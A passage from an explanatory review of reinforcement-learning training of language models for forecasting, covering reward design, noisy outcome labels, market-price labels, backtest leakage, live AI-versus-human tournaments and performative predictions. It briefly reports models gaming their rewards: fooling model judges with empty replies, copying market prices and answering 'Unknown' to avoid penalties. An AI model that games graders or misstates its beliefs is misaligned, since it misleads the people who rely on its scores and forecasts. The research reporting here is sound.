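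The damage is easy to miss because it barely changes accuracy. In the gene experiment, the two versions were 67% and 68% accurate at saying which outcome was more likely. Ye and colleagues found the same on real events. They trained two pairs of models, one with Brier rewards and one with log rewards, and the models in each pair differed only in the division. In both pairs, the division made the probabilities worse and left accuracy about the same. They also point out that with three or more outcomes, the division can flatten a forecast instead of making it overconfident, or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on the standard deviations.

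In their earlier Polymarket experiment, Turtel and colleagues tried GRPO with and without the division. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, which it described as extremely unlikely. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were so extreme, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into gibberish. The researchers warn that updates without the division are more sensitive to unusually large errors, and they added penalties for garbled text.

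### One event is a 0 or a 1

Even a correctly built reward is noisy, since each outcome is partly luck. In the example with two forecasts, 0.6 scores better than 0.9 by 0.03 on average, but worse on 70% of questions. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.27 per question. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error after roughly 340 independent questions of this kind.

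Sampling more forecasts per question doesn't reduce this noise and can cause problems. In a later post, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, Levy reports that a large group of forecasts from a small model will always include 0% and 100%, one of which will turn out to be exactly right. Levy suggests asking when something will happen instead of whether it will happen by a deadline, because a date gives the model more information than a yes or no.

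Repeating the questions doesn't help either, because on a second pass the model would start to learn the outcomes themselves. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed the model each question only once, in chronological order. Levy compares the noise to that in pretraining, where a model sometimes predicts the next word sensibly and is penalized because the writer made a typo. Developers deal with this by making the updates smaller as training goes on, so that each later update has little effect and the errors average out.

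Levy tested the effect of chance more directly in the October 2025 thesis, using grade-school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75, so that each answer could be treated as a percentage. Levy rewarded one model according to how close it came to the exact answer. For a second model, Levy replaced each answer with the result of a weighted coin flip, so an answer of 60 became 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. Levy rewarded a third model only for using the right format.

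After 512 examples, the model with exact answers solved about 0.75 of the problems and the format-only model about 0.675. The model trained on coin flips averaged about 0.65 over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Levy concluded that feedback this noisy is usually worse than no feedback about the answers. The coin-flip average was four standard deviations below the exact-answer score but only one below the format-only score, and in one early run the coin-flip model did nearly as well as the model with exact answers.

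The experiment also has a flaw, because all of its training runs divided by the standard deviation. With exact answers, this wouldn't change which of two answers earned more, but with coin flips it would push a model that had correctly worked out 60 toward a higher number. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the damage came from chance and how much from the division. Levy acknowledged the problem with regret in a note added to the thesis on October 25, 2026, and wrote that it weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

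Those results include another failed attempt. Models of up to 14 billion parameters trained on resolved forecasting questions and could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. They ended up answering 50% to every question, which guarantees a Brier score of 0.25. Levy attributed this to noise. The division doesn't obviously explain the failure, because it would normally push forecasts toward 0 or 100%.

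### Market prices as labels

Levy's remedy in the thesis was to replace the outcome with a market price. If the price of a bet implies a 70% chance, the label is 0.7 instead of 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.6 is then closer than 0.9 every time, and the model doesn't need hundreds of questions to find that out. For the reward, Levy used the log score the forecast would earn on average if the price were the true chance:

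m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p)

where m is the market price and p the forecast.

Levy trained small models this way on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most betting. Each question came with its resolution rules and another model's summary of relevant news. The scores measured agreement with the market rather than with what later happened. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62.

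Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters leveled off at about the same point as the smallest one, which suggests that the news summaries limited all three. One question was whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by July 11, 2025. The summary wrongly implied that it had been, and the model answered 100%, although the market probability was 0.6%. A summary can also reveal the label by quoting the price. Levy's 2026 note reports that 8 of the 1,024 summaries contained the current price or something close to it, too few to explain the advantage over Claude.

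Training on prices avoided both the noise in outcomes and the problem with dividing by the standard deviation. A fixed price gives each forecast a fixed reward, so the division can't reverse the ranking of two forecasts. The thesis's comparison between prices and outcomes was therefore biased toward prices, and their advantage may be smaller than it appeared.

Market prices tend to be very good forecasts. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), several kinds of statistical model used trading histories to predict how the markets would resolve. None matched the latest price on either the Brier score or the log score, though the test covered only 18 markets.

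Prices also contain errors, though. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that whether the price or the outcome is the better label depends on how many similar events there are. For a single event, the price is likely to be much closer to the true chance than an outcome of 0 or 1. With many similar events, the luck in the outcomes averages out, and the errors in the prices become the bigger problem. For example, suppose a market is always 5 percentage points too high on events with a true chance of 70%. After about 84 such events, the average outcome will typically be as close to 70% as the price is, and with more events it will typically be closer.

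Lee and colleagues also discuss ways to combine the market price with the outcome. In one earlier project, the researchers accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct. Another option is to use a later price. For a question asked in December, the February price reflects two more months of news and is available even if the event hasn't been settled. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the later price was sometimes a better label than either the December price or the final outcome.

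Levy has since gone back to training on outcomes, in an environment where the model can search for its own evidence. According to *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, training on prices improved the model quickly on heavily traded questions but carried over poorly to others. Levy guesses that people write a lot online about the questions they bet on most, so the model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of working out its own, which doesn't help with questions that few people have discussed.

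## What training on resolved events has achieved

Although single outcomes are noisy, training on them has made several groups' models much better at forecasting. A small or medium-sized model trained this way typically forecasts about as well as a much larger one without such training. The most accurate AI forecasters are now close to the best human ones, but this seems to be mainly because they use strong general-purpose models, search thoroughly and pool many forecasts.

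### Catching up with larger models

In their Polymarket experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the 10,000 real questions and another 100,000 that a language model had written from news and similar sources. They tested it on 1,265 later questions and took the median of seven forecasts for each.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
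| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| 14B model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the model's gap to the market. The trained model's lead over o1 was small but statistically significant. A version trained with GRPO scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not significant. Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose proprietary method produced the 100,000 extra questions.

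In simulated betting, the model bought one share on each question, which would pay $1 if the bet won. It bet on yes if its forecast was above the market price and on no if below, and paid an extra cent to cover fees. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, or about 12%. Bets based on o1's forecasts made $39, and even the untrained model made money.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit from it, because the simulation always bets one share and uses the forecast only to choose a side. Suppose the price is 50%, the true chance is 60% and the model forecasts 90%. The model is three times as far from the truth as the market is, but a share bought for 51 cents still earns 9 cents on average. Nearly all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions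 where prices were far from 50%, the bets did no better than chance. The forecasts therefore held some information that the prices lacked, at least for close questions. It is less certain that anyone could have collected the profit, since a thinly traded market may have no seller at a cent above the last price.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and three colleagues at Lightning Rod Labs tested their model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Training lowered the Brier score of Qwen3-32B from 0.247 to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, a model of the same generation with seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211. The median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B scored only slightly better than a single forecast, at 0.239, so averaging can't explain the gain. On 500 questions produced by the same method as the 5,120 training questions, training lowered the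 score from 0.243 to 0.198, and the larger model scored 0.226.

The untrained model was hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Poor calibration was much of the problem. Training reduced the model's calibration error on the Metaculus questions from 0.218 to 0.104. Miscalibration adds at least the square of the calibration error to a Brier score, so it added at least 0.047 before training and 0.011 after. If the real contributions were near those minimums, about half of the improvement came from better calibration, and the rest from better separating likely events from unlikely ones. Developers can also get some of the improvement in calibration by adjusting an untrained model's forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), most winners of its tournaments for AI forecasters do this.

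Mantic started from a stronger position. Its research agents search for relevant information, and a second model forecasts from their summary. Thinking Machines, which sells the training service Mantic used, reports that Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b as the second model on about 10,000 questions. The test used Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 and a log score rescaled so that always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This gain is equivalent to raising the probability given to the correct outcome from 65% to 69% on every question. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions in the previous tournament that resolved yes, would have scored 22.3.

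### Questions that need a name

Yes-or-no questions make noisy training material, partly because bad reasoning gives the right answer about half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead trained on questions whose answer is much less likely to be guessed by luck, such as the name of the person who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. They released their data and models.

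Chandak and colleagues used one language model to write up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles, and another to discard those that were ambiguous, asked about the past or gave away the answer. About 52,000 questions, or 7%, remained. The forecasting model gives a short answer and the probability q that it is right. A grading model then decides whether the answer means the same as the recorded one, so that "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counts as "Geoffrey Hinton." Grading therefore depends again on a model's reading of the answer. A short name leaves little room for persuasion, but Zhao and colleagues fooled judges with empty replies even though those judges also had the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues checked grades by hand and found at least 95% accurate.

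A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². This is a version of the Brier score, and the best q is the true chance of being right. It does little to encourage guessing on hard questions, though. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance, stating q = 0.1 earns on average

0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × (−0.01) = 0.01

Answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0 earns 0, almost as much as the guess, and a model trained on this reward did so about 40% of the time. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 1 for a correct answer. This raised the average reward for the guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability q, the model still does best by stating its honest probability for any given answer.

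The final model, with 8 billion parameters, was tested on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets that had supplied no training questions. It had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, and it was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but less accurate than some other large models. It improved on binary Metaculus questions but remained behind a few larger models. Performance kept improving with more training data. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model with no reinforcement learning for reasoning, gained 25 percentage points in accuracy.

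### Letting the model do its own research

In all of these experiments, the models were given evidence that someone else had already gathered. News summaries seem to have limited the models in Levy's thesis, and Mantic's results suggest a similar limit. Training added 7 points when Mantic's model had the research agents and special tools for building a forecast, but only 3 points without them. Without them, the trained model never reached the score that the untrained model got with them.

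Levy therefore built an imitation of the internet as it stood on the forecast date. The model can search old versions of Wikipedia and a news archive, open web pages as the Wayback Machine saved them, and look up financial data and Google search trends that stop at that date. Levy trained DeepSeek V3.1 in this environment for a few thousand dollars and tested it on 100 questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters. By Levy's account, it easily beat much larger commercial models, and its scores were still improving when training stopped. Training with as few as three tool calls per question carried over to tests that allowed ten. This saved a lot of money, because long searches are expensive to train on. But with only 100 questions, luck will typically shift the average difference between two forecasters by almost 0.03 if the gap between them varies from question to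 question as much as in the earlier example with 0.6 and 0.9.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a weaker result. The researchers, who work for a company called Future Principle, trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The model did its own searching and could not see the market price. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.27 and 0.29 for three other commercial models given the same tools. The market price scored about 0.189. The researchers present this as beating the frontier at about 5% of the cost. The cost saving is real, but the difference from Opus is tiny, and answering 50% to every question would have beaten both Opus and the trained model.

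The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those priced between 10% and 90%. Before training, the model gave no forecast on 21% of questions; afterward, it almost always gave one. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Search attempts fell from 3.8 per question to 2.25 because the model learned to stop repeating searches that returned nothing.

Many searches returned nothing because a filter removed anything that might reveal the outcome. In one published transcript, dated June 11, 2026, the model was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected two pages that the model tried to open, and one search returned only an article from August 2024. The model ended up searching for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign. Its forecast of 20% scored well, because no meeting took place, but it had found very little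 information about June 2026.

### How a backtest can give away the answer

All of these results except Levy's tournament entry come from backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened and is supposed to use only information from before them. But information about the outcome can reach the model, a problem known as leakage. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. The Nobel committee announced the prize in October, but one result with a listed date of January 14, 2024 highlighted it, so a model forecasting the winner could have read the answer.

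A search engine can leak information about the future even when it returns only old pages, because it ranks them using later data. This leak is harder to filter out than a page that contains later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got an article on how the Electoral College works. The article itself may contain nothing from the future, but it ranks highly for that date because of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, so its appearance in the results hints that something political will happen then.

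The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a backtest in 2025 included a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 had settled the question, but she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A forecaster that knew the test date could therefore infer that the answer was no, because a yes could not yet have been known. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one widely used set of questions had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another set were trivial for a similar reason.

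Small amounts of leakage matter because the differences between forecasters are small. If a model would have a Brier score of 0.20 without leakage but finds the answer to one question in ten, it will score about 0.18. That 0.02 improvement is larger than the gap between Turtel and colleagues' Polymarket model and o1. When two models see the same articles that leak answers, both scores improve, so their ranking may not change, but it would be unfair to compare either model with people who forecast before the events were resolved.

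Leakage during training rewards the model for spotting clues instead of forecasting. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues initially selected contained the answer in their text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made a model worse at forecasting. Removing the leaked answers made training helpful, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

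The researchers took different precautions against revealing the answers. For the Polymarket test, Turtel and colleagues used only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, which deals with the Queen Elizabeth problem, and had OpenAI's o3 flag questions whose news stories revealed too much. Chandak and colleagues avoided search engines. They used articles from monthly snapshots of the news, up to a month before each question resolved, and these still raised the accuracy of various models by 9 to 18 percent. In *Future-as-Label*, a model wrote each question using only articles from before the forecast date, so it couldn't build the question around what happened. Chandak and colleagues wrote their questions from articles that reported the answer, then used filtering to remove traces of it and checked the final test questions by hand.

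Some leaks of future information are hard to prevent completely. A model may have learned about events after its stated knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o normally behaved as if it had no information from after October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They acknowledge that the answer might have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a possible meeting. Training can also leak information, because a model that has learned how an election ended will answer later questions about the new government more easily. Putting the questions in chronological order limits this, though Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between chronological and shuffled training.

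Even a backtest without leaks covers only one stretch of history. Many political and economic questions from 2025 depended on who had won the US election, so a forecaster that had been certain of the right winner would score very well on all of them. If researchers test many models, the one with the best score may just have made a lucky guess like this. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods and, for final claims, using live forecasts of events that haven't happened yet.

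### Live tournaments

Live forecasting removes leakage, because the answer doesn't exist when the model makes its forecast. Metaculus runs FutureEval, the best-known series of live contests between AI systems and people. Developers enter bots that research and answer questions without human help. Ten experienced forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their results on other questions, so that a bot can't join the team through luck on the shared ones.

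The Pros won easily at first. The bot team's average score against them was −11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 it was −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The summer results were closer still. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, since the test could easily miss a difference of a point or two. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually, down from nine in the spring.

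In late August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) says that language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters AI systems in such competitions.

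### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs another live test, ForecastBench. Each round has 250 questions from forecasting sites and 250 generated from data series such as stock prices and counts of armed conflicts. The test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the scores of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system was also the first identified AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from forecasting sites. These questions often concern one-off events, where an AI system gains less from looking up large amounts of data.

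A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024. They had worked mostly alone with little chance to update, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The AI systems had kept improving and had answered later questions, so comparing the two groups on ForecastBench requires a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

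FutureEval largely avoids this problem because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots at about the same time. Good Judgment cited a Metaculus report that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin," but that was not true of the spring 2026 contest. Given both tests, the best AI systems are probably close to strong human forecasters on short-term public questions. The tests don't show whether those systems match a team of superforecasters who can argue with one another, or how either group would do on questions that few people have thought about.

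### Copying the market price

For each question taken from a forecasting site, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price or crowd forecast. A system can therefore do well by repeating the price, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Lightning Rod Labs wrote in a July 2026 post on the results that there is "nothing to memorize and nothing to look up" because the events haven't happened yet, but this applies only to the outcomes.

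Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much copying would earn. ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √score)

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores about 50, and a perfect one scores 100. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93 in August 2026. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Most of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

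Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none beat it convincingly once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price forecasters saw, but the calculation uses the price ten days later, when forecasts were due, which is somewhat harder to beat. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than they would have by copying the displayed price.

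But copying can't explain the top scores. Cassi's system scored 5.67 points above the copying line, and the superforecasters scored 4.67 above. Tested individually, each also beat the later price by a statistically significant margin. Other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the test, so there is a good case for not correcting their results as if they had been picked for scoring highest among the 527. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some referred to them in their explanations.

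Copying the market price therefore does improve scores on questions from forecasting sites, up to a level that most entries don't reach. Half of the questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on the price. The cleanest way to measure a system's own forecasting is to hide the price, as Afifi and colleagues did. Showing it improved the Brier scores of commercial models by 0.055 to 0.075 and those of the 35-billion-parameter model by about 0.04, whether or not they had trained it. These gains are several times larger than any they got from training, and the choice of which models see the price can change which one scores best.

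Live tournaments don't rule out copying either. Metaculus hides its Pros' forecasts, but a bot can still look for a similar question on another site. In a Metaculus survey of bot developers, bots that checked similar questions and markets tended to score better (a correlation of 0.34 across about 40 bots). However, Metaculus tested 33 features, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Using the market is sensible for someone who only wants a good forecast, but it is a problem when people use the score to judge how well the model could do on a question that has no market.

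### How much comes from outcome training

The strongest evidence for outcome training comes from comparisons in which little else changed. *Future-as-Label* tested the same model before and after training, with the same information each time, and training produced a gain several times larger than averaging seven forecasts did. Mantic's 7-point gain is similar evidence, because the research summaries stayed the same.

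The leading systems provide much weaker evidence for training on resolved events. When Mantic beat the Metaculus community forecast and most professional forecasters in fall 2025, it was using general-purpose models that it had not trained to forecast. Thinking Machines describes combining such a model with specialized research as the most successful approach in tournaments. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, fits this description. Its developer says it runs several search services at once, passes the results to commercial models and combines repeated forecasts. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and uses another model to weigh the reasoning of several forecasters. Some leading entries may include models trained on outcomes, since ForecastBench allows them and not every company describes its methods.

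Scaffolding, the search and pooling built around a model, matters a good deal. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give each model the same simple prompt and usually a summary of the news. One of them, using o1, won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026 none reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, if the model is already strong. It also found that winning bots use more research sources, about 1.7 on average compared with 1.0 for the others.

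Adding forecasts helps only if they are good. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the Pros, while a team of the ten best bots nearly matched them.

Levy thinks outcome training has achieved little at the frontier because the large AI companies have barely tried it. Levy estimates that a few thousand dollars of training improved DeepSeek V3.1's forecasts more than the best general models improved in the two years between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A version of the trained model entered Metaculus competitions in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars, so at least some of its skill carried over from the simulated internet to the real one. But Levy acknowledges that it trailed the best systems, which relied on elaborate searching and several models.

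Outcome training and scaffolding can also work together. Mantic searched for the combination of five forecasts that scored best on its test questions, and the best one used two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model was only slightly more accurate than Gemini alone, but its errors were less like those of the other models, so averaging canceled more of them out. Mantic appears to have chosen and scored the combination on the same questions, which would exaggerate the benefit. Still, when it removed each model in turn and searched again for the best combination, removing the trained model hurt performance more than removing any other model except Grok 4.

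## Events that cannot serve as labels

The models in these experiments learned from events that happened soon after the forecast date and didn't depend on the forecast. Many questions that matter to a government or a company don't have such outcomes. The outcome may come decades too late to be used in training, or it may be what would have followed from a choice that nobody made. It may also depend on the forecast itself, or on how someone interprets a word in the question.

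### Distant events

A question about 2050 gives no reward until 2050, long after today's models have finished training. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, points out that long delays also remove the cycle of predicting, checking and improving.

Training on short-term questions instead may teach habits that fail over longer periods. Sempere's example is the rule that things change more slowly than you think, which works well for next month but may work badly for the next twenty years. Rare disasters pose a similar problem. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, then in a year without one, the correct forecast of 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and a forecast of 0 gets a perfect score. A forecaster who ignores the risk therefore scores better until the catastrophe happens, and there is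 a 36% chance that it won't happen for 50 years.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI had solved one by September.

Developers can avoid the wait by using past events, since the outcome of a thirty-year forecast from 1990 is already known. However, the model's training data probably includes the outcome too. *SocietyBench* (2026), a test for forecasting models, disguises real episodes by replacing every name and shifting every date. The model receives an account of what happened up to a cutoff, then estimates either the probability that an event will occur within a given period or the date on which it will occur. Developers could use the same disguise to make training questions that span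 decades.

Disguising past events wouldn't work perfectly. A model may recognize the Soviet Union in a description of fifteen republics that split up after a failed coup, even if the country is renamed, and a description vague enough to prevent this may leave out facts a good forecaster needs. Even if the model never identifies the decade, it has learned from modern text that computers became small and cheap. There is also little history to use, because the years since 1900 contain only six separate twenty-year periods, and the events within each share causes such as wars.

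It is also unclear how much long-range forecasting skill there is to learn. Sempere cites a study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07 (0 is perfect), but the study was about features of world politics that change slowly. If only 8% of the possible changes had occurred, giving every change an 8% chance would have scored about the same.

Sempere also mentions asking what another group will forecast a year from now about the distant event. This produces a label within a year, but the label is that group's opinion. Developers can also check immediately whether a model's forecasts contradict one another, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

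### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first. One of Alexander's examples is how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, the crash forecast that assumed they would win never gets a score, and a prediction market would have to refund the bets.

Developers can skip conditional questions whose condition fails and train on the rest. This wastes data, but it causes no bias as long as the forecasts don't influence which conditions come true. It provides no labels for options that nobody ever chooses.

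Sometimes a decision-maker can try two options. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest asking a model which research project is most likely to succeed, then funding both its choice and another project picked at random. The model's reward depends on how much better its choice does. A foundation could afford to fund both projects, but an election puts only one candidate in office, so no one can observe what would have happened if the other had won.

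Even when the condition in a conditional question comes true, the outcome may not answer what people want to know. Alexander imagines asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes just because a bad economy in 2026 would both help the Democrats win and last into 2027, so it would not show whether electing Democrats harms the economy.

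This effect can be large. Suppose the economy before the election is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning, and the economy has a 70% chance of being bad the next year. If it is strong, these chances are 40% and 20%. The winner has no effect on the economy. Yet the economy will be bad after 53.3% of Democratic wins and only 32.5% of Democratic losses. A proper scoring rule would train a model to give these two numbers. They are the correct conditional probabilities, but anyone who read them as causal would wrongly blame the Democrats for the 21-point difference.

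Forecasters at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that adding more conditions can help. In this example, once the question specifies a weak economy before the election, the chance of a bad economy afterward is 70% whoever wins. Ten such yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but not for a model. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but no studies of how well it works. Someone still has to think of every important common cause, and only one of the 1,024 combinations will have an outcome.

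### Worlds that can be replayed

The Forecasting Research Institute tests causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Researchers can load the same saved game many times, so they can change one thing and see its effect.

Lee, Merrill and Karger first published this method in *ForecastBench-Sim* in June 2026. Computer-controlled civilizations played a game to turn 60, then the researchers gave language models a report on its state and asked about later turns. For causal questions, the researchers copied the saved game, switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the game continue. Everything else in the copy was the same, so a common cause could not explain a consistent difference between the two versions.

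Telling the models about the change made their forecasts for the altered game slightly more accurate on average. But in one control experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 on questions about the new republic, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The researchers describe these experiments as demonstrations.

A larger version of ForecastBench-Sim followed in November. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from turn 60 with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens estimates its true chance q, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. A forecast f can then be scored as (f − q)² rather than against a single 0 or 1, which removes almost all of the luck that makes real outcomes noisy labels.

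Replays also produce many rare events. The researchers used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, to ask questions about events such as disasters. A thousand replays took less than two minutes. On questions where the event had at most a 5% chance, the average true chance was 1.5%, but the average forecasts of the 24 models ranged from 5% to 30%.

For conditional questions in Freeciv, the models learned one fact about what happened after turn 60 and had to update an earlier forecast. The correct answer came from the replays in which that fact was true. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. On average, the updates did not improve the forecasts. No model did as well as a simple calculation that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in the other games.

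These conditional questions can still reflect common causes, because the replays in which a civilization loses a war may differ in many other ways from those in which it wins. For causal questions, the November study used Starsim, an epidemic simulation. The researchers vaccinated 25%, 50% or 90% of a simulated population of 5,000 on day 21 and compared the models' forecasts of new infections with 1,000 replays. The models did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast from textbook equations that used the same report.

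The models get only a report, while the replays start from the complete saved game, so even a perfect forecaster couldn't match q every time. This makes the scores harder to interpret but matters little for a training reward, since the best forecast is still the average of q over all the games that fit the report.

A bigger limitation is that the correct answers apply only to the game. Programmers wrote the rules for how a republic affects a Freeciv treasury, but no one has a complete set of rules for how an election affects a real economy. Replays could train a model to reason about causes in general, but they would not give it the answer to any causal question about the real world. Lee and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether training in simulations improves real forecasts.

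There is evidence that models make some of the same mistakes in simulations and in real forecasting. If a forecaster says there is a 75% chance that a number will be below some level, the number should exceed that level at most a quarter of the time. It did so 56% of the time in Freeciv at 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in forecasts of historical measles cases in US states at 20 weeks ahead. The models' rankings on the simulations also closely match their rankings on two real forecasting tests, though the match is weaker on the institute's own ForecastBench. The rankings may match mostly because more capable models do better at everything.

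### Forecasts that change the event

If a newspaper predicts that a bank will collapse, readers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. Researchers call such predictions performative. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) treat a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public.

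Suppose that publishing a forecast of p makes the true chance of an event 0.3 + 0.5p. The only honest forecast is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecast of 1 raises the true chance to 0.8. It scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.20. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does better by claiming certainty about an event it believes has an 80% chance.

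The Brier score stops being proper here because the forecaster can change the event's true chance q. For a forecast p, the expected score, where lower is better, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the usual proof treats the second term as fixed. If q = 0.3 + 0.5p, moving the forecast from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.04 to the first term, because the forecast is less accurate, but subtracts 0.08 from the second, because the event is more predictable. The expected score simplifies to 0.30 − 0.1p, so raising the forecast always improves it.

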